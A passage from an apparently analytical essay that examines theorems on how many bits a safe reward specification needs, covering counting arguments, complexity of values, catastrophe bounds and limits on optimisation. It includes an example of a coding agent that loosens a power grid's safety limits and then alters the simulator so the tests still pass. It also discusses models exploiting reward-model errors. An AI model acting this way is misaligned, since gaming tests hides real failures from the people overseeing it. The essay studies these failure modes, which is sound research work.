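Yao also seems to miscalculate N. With m yes-or-no features there are 2ᵐ situations and 2 to the power 2ᵐ functions, so for m = 10 the safe fraction is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. But Yao defines m as the number of distinct inputs, so there are only 2ᵐ functions and the fraction is 1 in 1,024. Even a fraction of 1 in 10³⁰⁸ would not show that a safe function is hard to find. For example, suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, which are the digits of two ten-digit binary numbers. "The first number is larger" is then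 one of 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible labellings, but a very simple program computes it correctly for every input.

#### Measure zero

Yao's claim that safe policies have measure zero is about volume, not description length. A network's parameters define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A set of points has measure zero if its volume is zero, like a line in three-dimensional space. Yao defines a network's safety margin as the distance from the inputs to the boundary where the network's decision changes, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least ε. The margin varies continuously with the parameters, and some small change will usually reduce it. Yao infers that every safe network has unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it, and that the safe set therefore has no volume.

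Both inferences fail. If a network's margin is 2ε, then by continuity every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above ε. A small ball of safe networks therefore surrounds it, so the safe set has positive volume. Even if there were unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe set could still have positive volume. For example, the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 have a total length of 1, even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to each of them.

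Yao's simulation also counts against the theorem, though Yao presents it as support. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1 per cent. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, random sampling would almost surely have found none. They are rare, at about one in 270, but a computer can find one in moments.

Several of Yao's other results depend on this one, including the theorems that training almost never reaches a safe policy and that no finite amount of data can guarantee one. Yao also extends the claim from perfect safety to small error rates, but makes a mistake in doing so. The policies with an error rate of up to, say, 0.1 per cent are a subset of those with an error rate of up to 1 per cent, and Yao reverses this relation.

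#### The difficulty of checking

The theorem about checking is much better. Yao takes any logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that acts unsafely on exactly those inputs that make the formula false, so the policy is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The construction works, but the specification in it is just "never act unsafely", so the difficulty of checking is no evidence that the specification is long.

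The proof also covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, and this hard region shrinks as systems become more complex. With 300 features, it contains only error rates below about 1 in 10⁹⁰. This contradicts Yao's statement that a tolerance of one error in a billion falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that the tests resemble the inputs the system will receive. That condition fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

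### The case that values are complex

Yudkowsky's thesis that values are complex is more modest than Yao's, and more plausible. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an AI system that tries to work out what people mean by worthwhile happiness. The system first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation a person living in a simulation. Each explanation adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky contrasts this with finding out the truth, which may amount to preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A system that has learned to do this can answer factual questions unlike any it has seen. Yudkowsky sees no comparably simple principle behind morality, so a system's good verdicts on familiar cases are weaker evidence that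 it will judge unfamiliar ones well.

Yudkowsky also uses a counting argument. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, so if values take 1,000 bytes to state, a much shorter statement probably does not exist. This holds for strings picked at random, but English prose is not random, and ordinary software shrinks a long text by more than half. Failed attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of it to pleasure, are better evidence that values have no short statement. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof that such attempts must fail.

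A length of 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits, which would fit in the 10,000-bit text. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows that something can be too complex for a simple principle and still be short enough to write down. The conjecture about formal specifications of more than a million lines implies a greater length, since a million lines of 40 characters each come to 320 million bits. That is a lot for people to write and check, but tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ bits that a patternless labelling of 300 features would need.

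### Upper bounds from brains and genes

Human values are produced by finite things, which is a good reason to think they are nothing like a random labelling. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for the principle that an object cannot be more complex than the program and data that define its construction. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) applies this to a person. The information needed to describe a brain is at most what the fertilised egg contained plus what came in after conception.

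The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that its 3 billion nucleotides hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the target of each takes 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the wiring, not a diagram of it. *Constructive connectomics* makes the same point about the mouse brain, arguing that treating its wiring as a generic table of connections allows for too many possible brains and so overestimates the information needed. The counting argument overestimates the length of a description of human values in the same way if it treats them as a generic table of verdicts.

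One objection in the discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* is that DNA does nothing without the machinery that interprets it. The reply is that unpacking a code cannot create design information. For example, the video game Minecraft generates whole landscapes from a short number, but a player who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The information in the cell's machinery should be counted along with the DNA, but it is also finite.

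A more serious problem is that people learn many of their values. As a commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* points out, simple reward circuits in the brain can still lead to complicated values, because experience is complicated. The genome alone therefore gives no upper limit on how complicated values can be, so the limit has to come from the adult brain. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate of about 5 bits for the strength of each connection, or 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. Adding Zador's figure for the wiring gives 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, about half a petabyte. That total includes whatever the person has absorbed from culture.

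If the brain's wiring and connection strengths determine how a person judges, a program that simulates the brain and outputs its verdicts completely specifies that person's judgements. The program would take up half a petabyte plus the code for simulating neurons. A patternless labelling of situations with 52 features takes more space than that, so nobody's judgements about situations with that many features can be patternless. Even separate descriptions of all eight billion people would take less space than a patternless labelling of situations with 85 features. Human values therefore belong to the tiny minority of labellings whose descriptions are short for the number of situations they cover.

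Nobody can write such a program today, and readers would learn very little from half a petabyte of wiring. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates how much information a system would need in a usable form. A zookeeper can keep one species alive with perhaps twenty thick books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, or about 100 megabytes. A hundred books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology, would take up between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte. The estimate is therefore 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, which fits on a memory stick. It is a guess based on the size of textbooks, and it assumes the system can already predict how people react. But an estimate for values with no pattern would be vastly larger.

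These bounds apply to values that brains produce. A philosopher who thinks right and wrong do not depend on anyone's judgement can reject them, though the counting argument would not show that such moral truths need a long description either. The bounds also leave out facts about the world. For example, a person may know exactly what counts as poisoning without knowing which mushrooms are poisonous.

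### Pointing to a source

A specification can be much shorter than the list of verdicts it determines if it refers to something that already exists. "Do only what this person would approve of" is one line. Picking out one of eight billion people takes 33 bits, while describing that person's brain may take 10¹⁵. This is consistent with the counting argument, because 33 bits still distinguish at most 2³³ objectives. Each of those objectives can be long to write out in full, because the specification refers to the information in the person's brain instead of including it. The labelling then has a short conditional description, meaning that a short program can produce it by consulting the person.

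Yudkowsky's thesis is compatible with this, because it rules out only simple "non-meta" solutions. The "meta" solutions include systems that ask people about ambiguous cases. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early proposal of this kind, in which the objective is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer.

In principle, the pointer could be shorter still. Yudkowsky considers a tiny program that re-runs evolution until a species like ours appears, then reads off its values. The program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the program's length, so Yudkowsky restricts the thesis to methods that are feasible and morally acceptable.

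Pointing works only if the system can tell what the pointer refers to. In the discussion of *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, one commenter cites studies in which a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls how good or evil its behaviour is, and takes this as a sign that values are simple. Another replies that the direction depends on everything else the model has learned about goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but sending that one number to an alien who had never heard of elephants would not explain what they are. According to another comment, a model with 8 billion one-byte parameters seems to hold a decent approximation of goodness, along with everything else it knows, in 8 gigabytes. Such a model could understand a short pointer, though perhaps not exactly as its designers meant it.

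The phrase "would approve of" leaves several choices open. A patient may accept an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate and refuse it when the surgeon mentions a 10 per cent death rate. Whoever writes the specification must decide how the system describes the options, how much the person knows, how long they may think and whether the system may try to persuade them. A system that is free to choose the wording can get approval for much that the person would otherwise reject. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody knows a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them.

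The person also cannot answer every question. At ten seconds each, a million situations would take about four months without sleep, and the trillion situations that arise from 40 features would take about 350,000 years. The system has to predict most answers from a few, and its predictions are again a learned objective that may be wrong.

Finally, someone has to decide whom to ask. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that when people cannot specify the decisions, they specify the procedure for making them, as a constitution does for laws. Their example is WeBuildAI, software that chooses who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs the scheme all have some voting power. Each participant can write down a model of their own preferences or let the software learn one. Participants don't have to write down the correct allocation for every donation, but they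 have to agree on how much each group's vote counts.

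## How many bits a safe reward function needs

The counting argument is about specifications that get every verdict right, or nearly every one. A designer might settle for much less, such as a system that makes many mistakes but no disastrous ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy calculate a minimum number of bits that even this requires, whereas Young's theorem shows only that some gap remains. They conclude that the minimum is prohibitively large for a sufficiently capable system.

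### Outcomes and baselines

In this model, an outcome is the whole course of events that the system influences. For a coding agent, that might consist of every future prompt, data file and test log. The environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true reward function, r*, assigns every outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the system receives a proxy reward function, r̂. Both are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. The system has perfect information about the environment and follows whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward.

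The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. One is the performance of an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward that any uninformed policy achieves.

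The other baseline is the performance of a perfect optimiser with an uninformed reward function, such as the output of an untrained network. A superintelligent robot with such a reward function would rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary pattern. The best expected true reward from such optimisation is called the primordial value, V̄. According to the paper, it is probably close to zero and far below V₀.

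Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below the catastrophe threshold, V†, which lies between the two baselines. V† can be anything from q = V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the optimiser with the uninformed goal obtains. The lower limit, q, also appears in the theorem.

In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid keeps its current value. But suppose its proxy reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This risks a catastrophic blackout. The authors concede that a designer can patch any such loophole once someone has identified it, but they think there are too many to list in advance.

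The theorem also uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which any policy produces it, averaged over the environments the system might face. For instance, a particular bridge on a particular site is unattainable if the ground turns out to be too soft. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome.

### The theorem

The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is

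D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the average number of bits per toss that someone wastes by using a code designed for the q coin for tosses of the p coin. It is zero if p = q. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. The order matters, since swapping the two coins gives 0.92 bits.

Theorem 1 states that if the system's expected true reward is at least V†, then

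I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V†‖q) / a.

It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the true reward function is independent of what the system can bring about.

The paper derives the bound for a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a, all independently. The system picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contains no information, the chosen outcome is safe with probability s. The bound gives the number of bits needed to raise this probability to V.

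Suppose a, the probability that an outcome is attainable, is 1/4. We can give every outcome one of four colours at random, then draw one colour and make only the outcomes of that colour attainable. Each outcome is still attainable with probability 1/4, independently of the others, so the problem is the same. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw.

One outcome of each colour scores highest under the proxy, and the system ends up with the top-scoring outcome of whichever colour is drawn. V is therefore the average, across the four colours, of the probability that the top-scoring outcome is safe. V_red is that probability for red.

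If the proxy carried no information about the red outcomes, the red favourite would be safe with probability s. To raise this probability to V_red, the proxy needs at least D(V_red‖s) bits about those outcomes. The mutual information between the rewards and the favourite is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. If we record only whether the favourite is safe, the divergence becomes D(V_red‖s), which by the data processing inequality cannot exceed the mutual information.

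Because rewards are independent, information about red outcomes reveals nothing about blue ones, so the bits needed for the four colours add up. For a given average V, their sum is smallest when all four favourites are equally likely to be safe, because D is convex in its first argument. This minimum is 4 × D(V‖s), or D(V‖s)/a with 1/a colours. If one outcome in eight is safe and the designer wants to be certain of a safe one, each colour takes 3 bits and the proxy needs at least 12.

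Any single safe outcome the designer names will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to contain about 1/a alternatives. The general theorem replaces s with q to allow for rewards other than 0 and 1.

The bound is not far from what a designer would need in the toy case. Suppose s is 0.01, a is one in a billion, and the designer wants a safe outcome half the time. A list of the first 683 million safe outcomes would be enough. Each outcome takes about 8 bits to encode, so the list takes 690 megabytes, while the lower bound is 290 megabytes.

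### Megabytes or billions of terabytes

The 290-megabyte figure is 2.3 billion bits, the product of a KL factor of 2.3 bits and an attainability factor of a billion. This is much less than the paper's estimate of millions or billions of terabytes, which assumes that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. The table shows the formula's results for a threshold of 0.5 and various values of the baseline term q.

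| Baseline term q | KL factor | Bound if a is one in a million | Bound if a is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 92 kilobytes | 92 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 290 kilobytes | 290 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power −1.6 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹² bits | a million terabytes | a billion terabytes |

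To get a KL factor of one terabyte, q has to be a decimal point followed by almost five trillion zeros.

For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At four bytes each, that is about 60 terabytes, or 200,000 times the 290 megabytes. A billion terabytes is 17 million times as large as the Llama 3 corpus. Newer training corpora are probably larger.

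The paper's estimate of terabytes seems to come from confusing two quantities. In its analysis, the KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, but the estimate uses the number needed to write an outcome down. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one from an agreed list, even if each entry is a terabyte long. With a threshold of 0.5, the KL factor for terabyte-long outcomes is at most about half a terabyte, and it gets that high only if exactly one outcome on the list is safe.

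On the other hand, "millions or billions" may be far too low for the attainability factor. If a log records 100 fair coin tosses that the system cannot influence, no policy produces any exact log with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound exceeds 10³⁰ bits. But specifying a good outcome wouldn't take that many bits, since the designer doesn't care how the coins land. The bound is so high only because the theorem treats every sequence of tosses as a separate outcome with its own unrelated reward.

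### Why the bound covers learned objectives

The theorem doesn't mention how the proxy came about. Suppose the designer sends a message M of k bits and the system builds its proxy from M alone. Then

k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M; r̂) ≥ I(r*; r̂).

A k-bit message has at most k bits of entropy, so by the data processing inequality, a proxy built from it alone can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward. This limit applies whether the message is a program, a written constitution or a set of human ratings.

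Letting the message vary in length barely reduces the number of bits needed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that the average length must still be at least I − log₂(I + 1) − log₂ e, where I is the mutual information. When I is 2.3 billion bits, this bound is less than 33 bits below I. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so if the message consists of such choices, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion of them.

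Unlike many arguments against handwritten rules, this theorem also applies to learned objectives, but only if its other assumptions hold. One of these, that rewards are independent, removes the learner's main advantage, which is the ability to infer some rewards from others.

### What happens when rewards follow a pattern

If rewards are independent, learning that one bridge is safe gives no information about whether an identical bridge painted a different colour is safe. A learning algorithm is useful because it generalises from its training cases to new ones. The labelling of outcomes in Theorem 1 is like the patternless labellings in the counting argument, but there is good reason to think human values are far from patternless.

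The same objection applies to attempts to get a large KL factor from the rarity of good outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses a Minecraft world of a billion cells that can each hold one of 440 kinds of block. Writing down one state of this world takes 1.1 gigabytes. Good states, which contain a city that a player would like, are extremely rare. Identifying one would take a great many bits if they were scattered without any pattern, but they have a pattern, and a player can describe much of it with a phrase such as "houses with parks between them", provided the system knows what houses and parks are.

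The paper acknowledges this problem and offers Theorem 2, which divides the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent, so the system generalises perfectly within a cell and not at all between cells. The bound is the same as before, except that a is now the highest attainability of any cell. This deals with the coin tosses, because a policy can reach the cell "the grid works, however the coins land" with a probability close to 1.

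The authors still doubt that generalisation helps enough. They consider a deterministic environment, in which each outcome is either attainable or not, and assume that all outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same circumstances. Grouping a billion outcomes then does not help, because if one of them is unattainable, they all are.

They defend this as an extreme version of the idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But two outcomes can be equally likely to be attainable and yet be attainable in different circumstances. Suppose a cell contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion. If they all depend on the same circumstances, the probability that at least one is attainable is also one in a billion, and the bound stays at 2.3 billion bits. If they depend on unrelated circumstances, that probability rises to 63 per cent, and the bound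 falls to 3.7 bits.

Reality is probably in between. Soft ground rules out many similar bridges, while a shortage of one kind of steel rules out only some of them. For the coding agent, one natural cell is "the grid runs roughly as it would have without the agent". If the agent can achieve this in 90 per cent of the environments it might face, a is at least 0.9 and the bound is at most 2.6 bits. An attainability of one in a billion also requires at least a billion cells, since some cell must always occur. The theorem therefore yields billions of bits only if there are at least a billion kinds of outcome whose values are unrelated.

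Learning theory offers a more realistic account of generalisation. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a language model that has to pick a good response from several candidates when the true reward function is known only to belong to some class. They define the alignment dimension of the class as the largest number of pairs of responses for which the class allows every combination of winners. With ten pairs, there are 1,024 ways to call one response in each pair good and the other bad. If each of these ways matches some reward function in the class, the dimension is at least ten. They prove that finite data are enough to learn the class if and only if its dimension is finite.

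When infinitely many rewards are independent, every combination of winners is possible and the dimension is infinite. Learning can be fast if the rewards follow rules of a limited form. Hanneke and colleagues report a result by Joshi and others for a finite class of reward functions: the learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the class's size, divided by the number of examples. The natural logarithm of the 3.5 billion rules about 20 features is 22, so a few thousand examples reduce the shortfall to around 1 per cent, up to a constant factor.

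These results also have restrictive assumptions. The true reward function must belong to the class, and the prompts must resemble those in the training data. In the setting of Hanneke and colleagues, the system also chooses only among responses from an existing model, which must give good ones reasonably often. If one response in ten is good, 46 candidates will include at least one good response 99 per cent of the time. This safeguard doesn't apply to a system that searches all possible outcomes for the highest proxy reward.

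Measuring generalisation would be better than assuming it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose training a system on many specific requirements and testing it on others it has not seen. A self-driving car might have one requirement about ordinary traffic and another about rare hazards, each with its own acceptable level of error. Their simplest method estimates how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on the training set. Violations are scored on a scale where the worst possible one scores 1. Estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes 3,506 newly drawn requirements with 10 examples of each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements.

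The test works only if somebody can draw requirements at random from a population that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list this as an open problem, along with the question of when systems will generalise to unseen requirements. Still, a good result on the test would be evidence that rewards are not independent in the way Theorem 1 requires.

### Does pretraining on human text count?

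Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already read an enormous amount of human writing. This text contains a great deal of information about what people like, fear and forbid. If it shapes the proxy, it seems fair to count it as part of the message. For a text T and ratings D, the total information is

I(r*; T, D) = I(r*; T) + I(r*; D | T).

The ratings then have to supply only what the text does not determine. Nobody knows how much of the 60 terabytes is about values, but 290 megabytes is 0.0005 per cent of the total.

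However, counting the text this way breaks the assumption in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, given the true reward function, the proxy provides no further information about the environment. A reward model trained on engineering manuals and newspapers violates this because the same text describes both what people want and how the world works. The paper's claim that its results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce therefore seems too strong.

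Alternatively, we can treat the text as background knowledge and apply the theorem to the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The assumption about the proxy may then hold, but it is no longer plausible that the rewards are independent. Someone who has read about bridges knows that if one design is dangerous, a slightly different one probably is too. The baseline term also changes, because the baseline reward function now includes what can be learned from the text. We would have to recalculate the bound, and it could be much lower.

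In the model, information affects what the system aims for only if it is in the proxy. A system may have learned in pretraining that people hate blackouts, but if its proxy rewards only a low outage count, that knowledge doesn't change its aim. Pretraining therefore helps only if the reward model uses such knowledge or the objective refers to it.

Marklund and colleagues point out that the present state of the world also reveals something about what people want, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings. The world also suits people partly because they evolved in it. For example, they need oxygen and the air contains it, although nobody chose the oxygen level. Under Theorem 1, the system cannot use such evidence to correct its proxy.

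The paper allows for most policies to lead to safe outcomes even though most outcomes are unsafe, because random behaviour rarely achieves anything drastic. Suppose that in the toy case 90 per cent of policies are safe but only 1 per cent of outcomes are. A system that picks a policy at random then succeeds 90 per cent of the time with no information at all. The system in the theorem needs at least 2.3 billion bits to succeed half the time, because it chooses the outcome its proxy ranks highest and makes no use of the fact that ordinary behaviour is usually harmless. The requirement comes from maximising a fixed proxy, and a system that treated its proxy as fallible evidence might not need those bits.

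### A changed definition of catastrophe

In November 2026 Marklund and colleagues revised their definition of catastrophe. An early version of their March paper had defined it by what a highly competent optimiser of an unrelated goal would achieve. They now object to that definition because it depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

They replace the two reference points. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a course of events that is independent of the true reward function and has the shortest description. In Minecraft, this might mean filling every cell with a random block, or leaving the whole world empty. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is at or below

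η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

When a robot knocks over a vase, the value falls slightly below the baseline, so η is small. Losing everything people have built corresponds to η = 1. In one example, a person moves around a grid of 48 by 48 squares towards a place they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so any value below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

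This definition is clearer, and it no longer requires guessing what a misguided superintelligence would do. But the follow-up doesn't prove a new bound on the number of bits. Using the new definition in the earlier argument would require showing that optimising a proxy with too little information leads to performance near the orthogonal value, which was part of the old definition.

### How much depends on perfect optimisation

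The system in the theorem finds the policy that scores highest on its proxy, so even rare errors in the proxy matter. Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, and the proxy classifies all of these as safe, along with 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. It classifies 99 per cent of outcomes correctly, but nearly half of those it classifies as safe are unsafe, so a system that picks one of them at random fails almost half the time.

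A proxy whose error is small for every policy is much safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof that if the proxy is never off by more than ε, the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best policy. The chosen policy's score may be up to ε too high, and the best policy's up to ε too low. With an error of at most 0.05 everywhere, the loss is at most 0.1. A small error on tested examples does not guarantee this bound, because optimisation may lead the system to policies that nobody tested.

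Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example in which an optimiser performs very badly because its reward function only slightly confuses means with ends. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any amount of misspecification allows some catastrophic proxy, but calls the proxy in its proof "not particularly natural". Theorem 1 is stronger in that it concerns average performance under a prior rather than the worst proxy, but the prior is unrealistic.

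### Limited optimisation

The paper's own remedy is to make the system optimise less. In Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, the system starts from P₀, a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. It then chooses the new distribution that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the new distribution's KL divergence from P₀. Each policy's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward. λ measures the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows, the system approaches a perfect optimiser over the policies in P₀.

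A small example illustrates the effect. Let there be 1,000 policies:

- 500 ordinary ones, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0;
- 499 good ones, with a true value of 0.7 and a proxy reward of 1;
- one that exploits a loophole, with a true value of 0 and a proxy reward of 5.

If the system picks at random, its expected true value is 0.599. At λ = 0.5 this rises to 0.619, because the system picks good policies more often and is still unlikely to pick the loophole. The value falls back to 0.598 at λ = 1, then to 0.11 at λ = 2, because the system then picks the loophole 84 per cent of the time.

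Theorem 3 states that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information makes the system do better than V₀ at some positive λ. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out to be better than others. The proof adds random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. Because the noise favours no policy, the first small increase in λ shifts weight towards better policies on average.

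The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists but gives no method for finding it. The improvement over V₀ may be tiny, and the result covers only one convenient kind of proxy. A real proxy may have errors that systematically favour bad policies, as in the energy grid case, and then even a little optimisation can do harm.

Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version and by stopping training early. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exact formula for how much reward a model gains from alignment, including the gain under a second reward function that the training did not use. A developer can calculate these gains before training, using only samples from the original model and their scores. The second gain indicates true performance only if the second reward function is a good approximation of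 the true one.

A KL penalty can also fail to stop a model from exploiting a rare but large error in the reward model. Suppose the original model produces some meaningless text once in a billion responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. Raising its frequency to 1 per cent adds only about 0.2 bits of KL divergence but increases the expected proxy reward by 100. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which extreme reward values are much more common than a bell curve predicts, and experiments with a different penalty based on Rényi divergence.

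Limiting optimisation also limits what a system can achieve, and the paper treats reducing the risk without this sacrifice as an open problem. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters after training, and the frozen model does not explicitly maximise anything. The paper also leaves open whether such a model behaves as if it did, and so whether the theorem applies much to today's systems.

### Letting the objective change

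The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that much safety research also treats an objective as fixed once someone has specified it. The entire attainability factor comes from this assumption. The designer in the toy case needs a contingency plan with hundreds of millions of entries only because nobody knows yet which outcomes will be attainable.

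Suppose instead that the system first finds out which outcomes are attainable, then proposes them one at a time for the designer to answer yes or no. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one proposal is safe after 69 answers. The same goal took at least 2.3 billion bits when the designer had to specify everything in advance.

The paper suggests online learning of this kind. The system can ask questions, receive feedback while the designer watches it act, and learn from the environment what the designer wants. The paper does not prove that any of this averts catastrophe. The calculation with 69 answers is optimistic because it covers a single decision and assumes the designer can recognise a safe outcome from its description, which is hard if the description is a terabyte of logs.

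## When leaving something out does damage

A thermostat's specification covers room temperature and leaves out friendship, justice and nearly everything else people value. This does no harm, because a thermostat can hardly affect those things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that "incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification". The paper counts a specification as defective if a policy that scores highest under it could be unacceptable under the true objective. Even then, limits on what the system may do could prevent the harm. Anyone arguing that an incomplete specification is dangerous therefore has to show that the system will sacrifice what the specification leaves out.

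### Shared resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tried to show this with a model. The model represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. True utility, U, increases with every attribute. The designer can mention only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and gives the system a proxy utility that increases with each of those J.

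The attributes compete for resources. A cost function, C, increases with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The system moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can get. The designer knows nothing else about the route it takes.

In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. True utility rises at first, but eventually falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

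Theorem 1 states that if the system settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. This is because if an unmentioned attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

### Happiness and beauty

A final state with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum may still be better than the starting point. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each further unit of an attribute therefore costs twice as much as the one before. The proxy is happiness alone. Starting from 3 units of each, the system might take this route:

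| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step uses spare resources, so it increases happiness without reducing beauty. After that, each added unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, and true utility ends up well below 6. The best feasible state has 3.32 units of each and a true utility of 6.64.

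But if the system starts with 2 units of each, it reaches the same final state and true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The lower bound on beauty prevents the damage. If beauty could fall below about −0.26, optimising the proxy would do harm from this starting point too. If it could fall to −10, the system would gain another 0.07 units of happiness but lose 10 units of beauty, and true utility would fall to −5.68.

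Theorem 2 generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below, provided some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out if and only if the problem meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that changing the world further and further in any one direction, ignoring the lower bounds, must eventually become too costly or push utility below any given level. Diminishing returns or rising costs usually ensure compactness.

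Compactness fails if one attribute can make up for another at a constant, favourable rate. In another of Neth's examples, x + y may not exceed 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy includes only y. The system ends up with x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises true utility, so leaving out x does no harm.

Neth has two objections to Theorem 2. First, it shows only what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. For example, a formula can map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how states rank. The system would do just as much harm from the first starting point, but the theorem would no longer apply.

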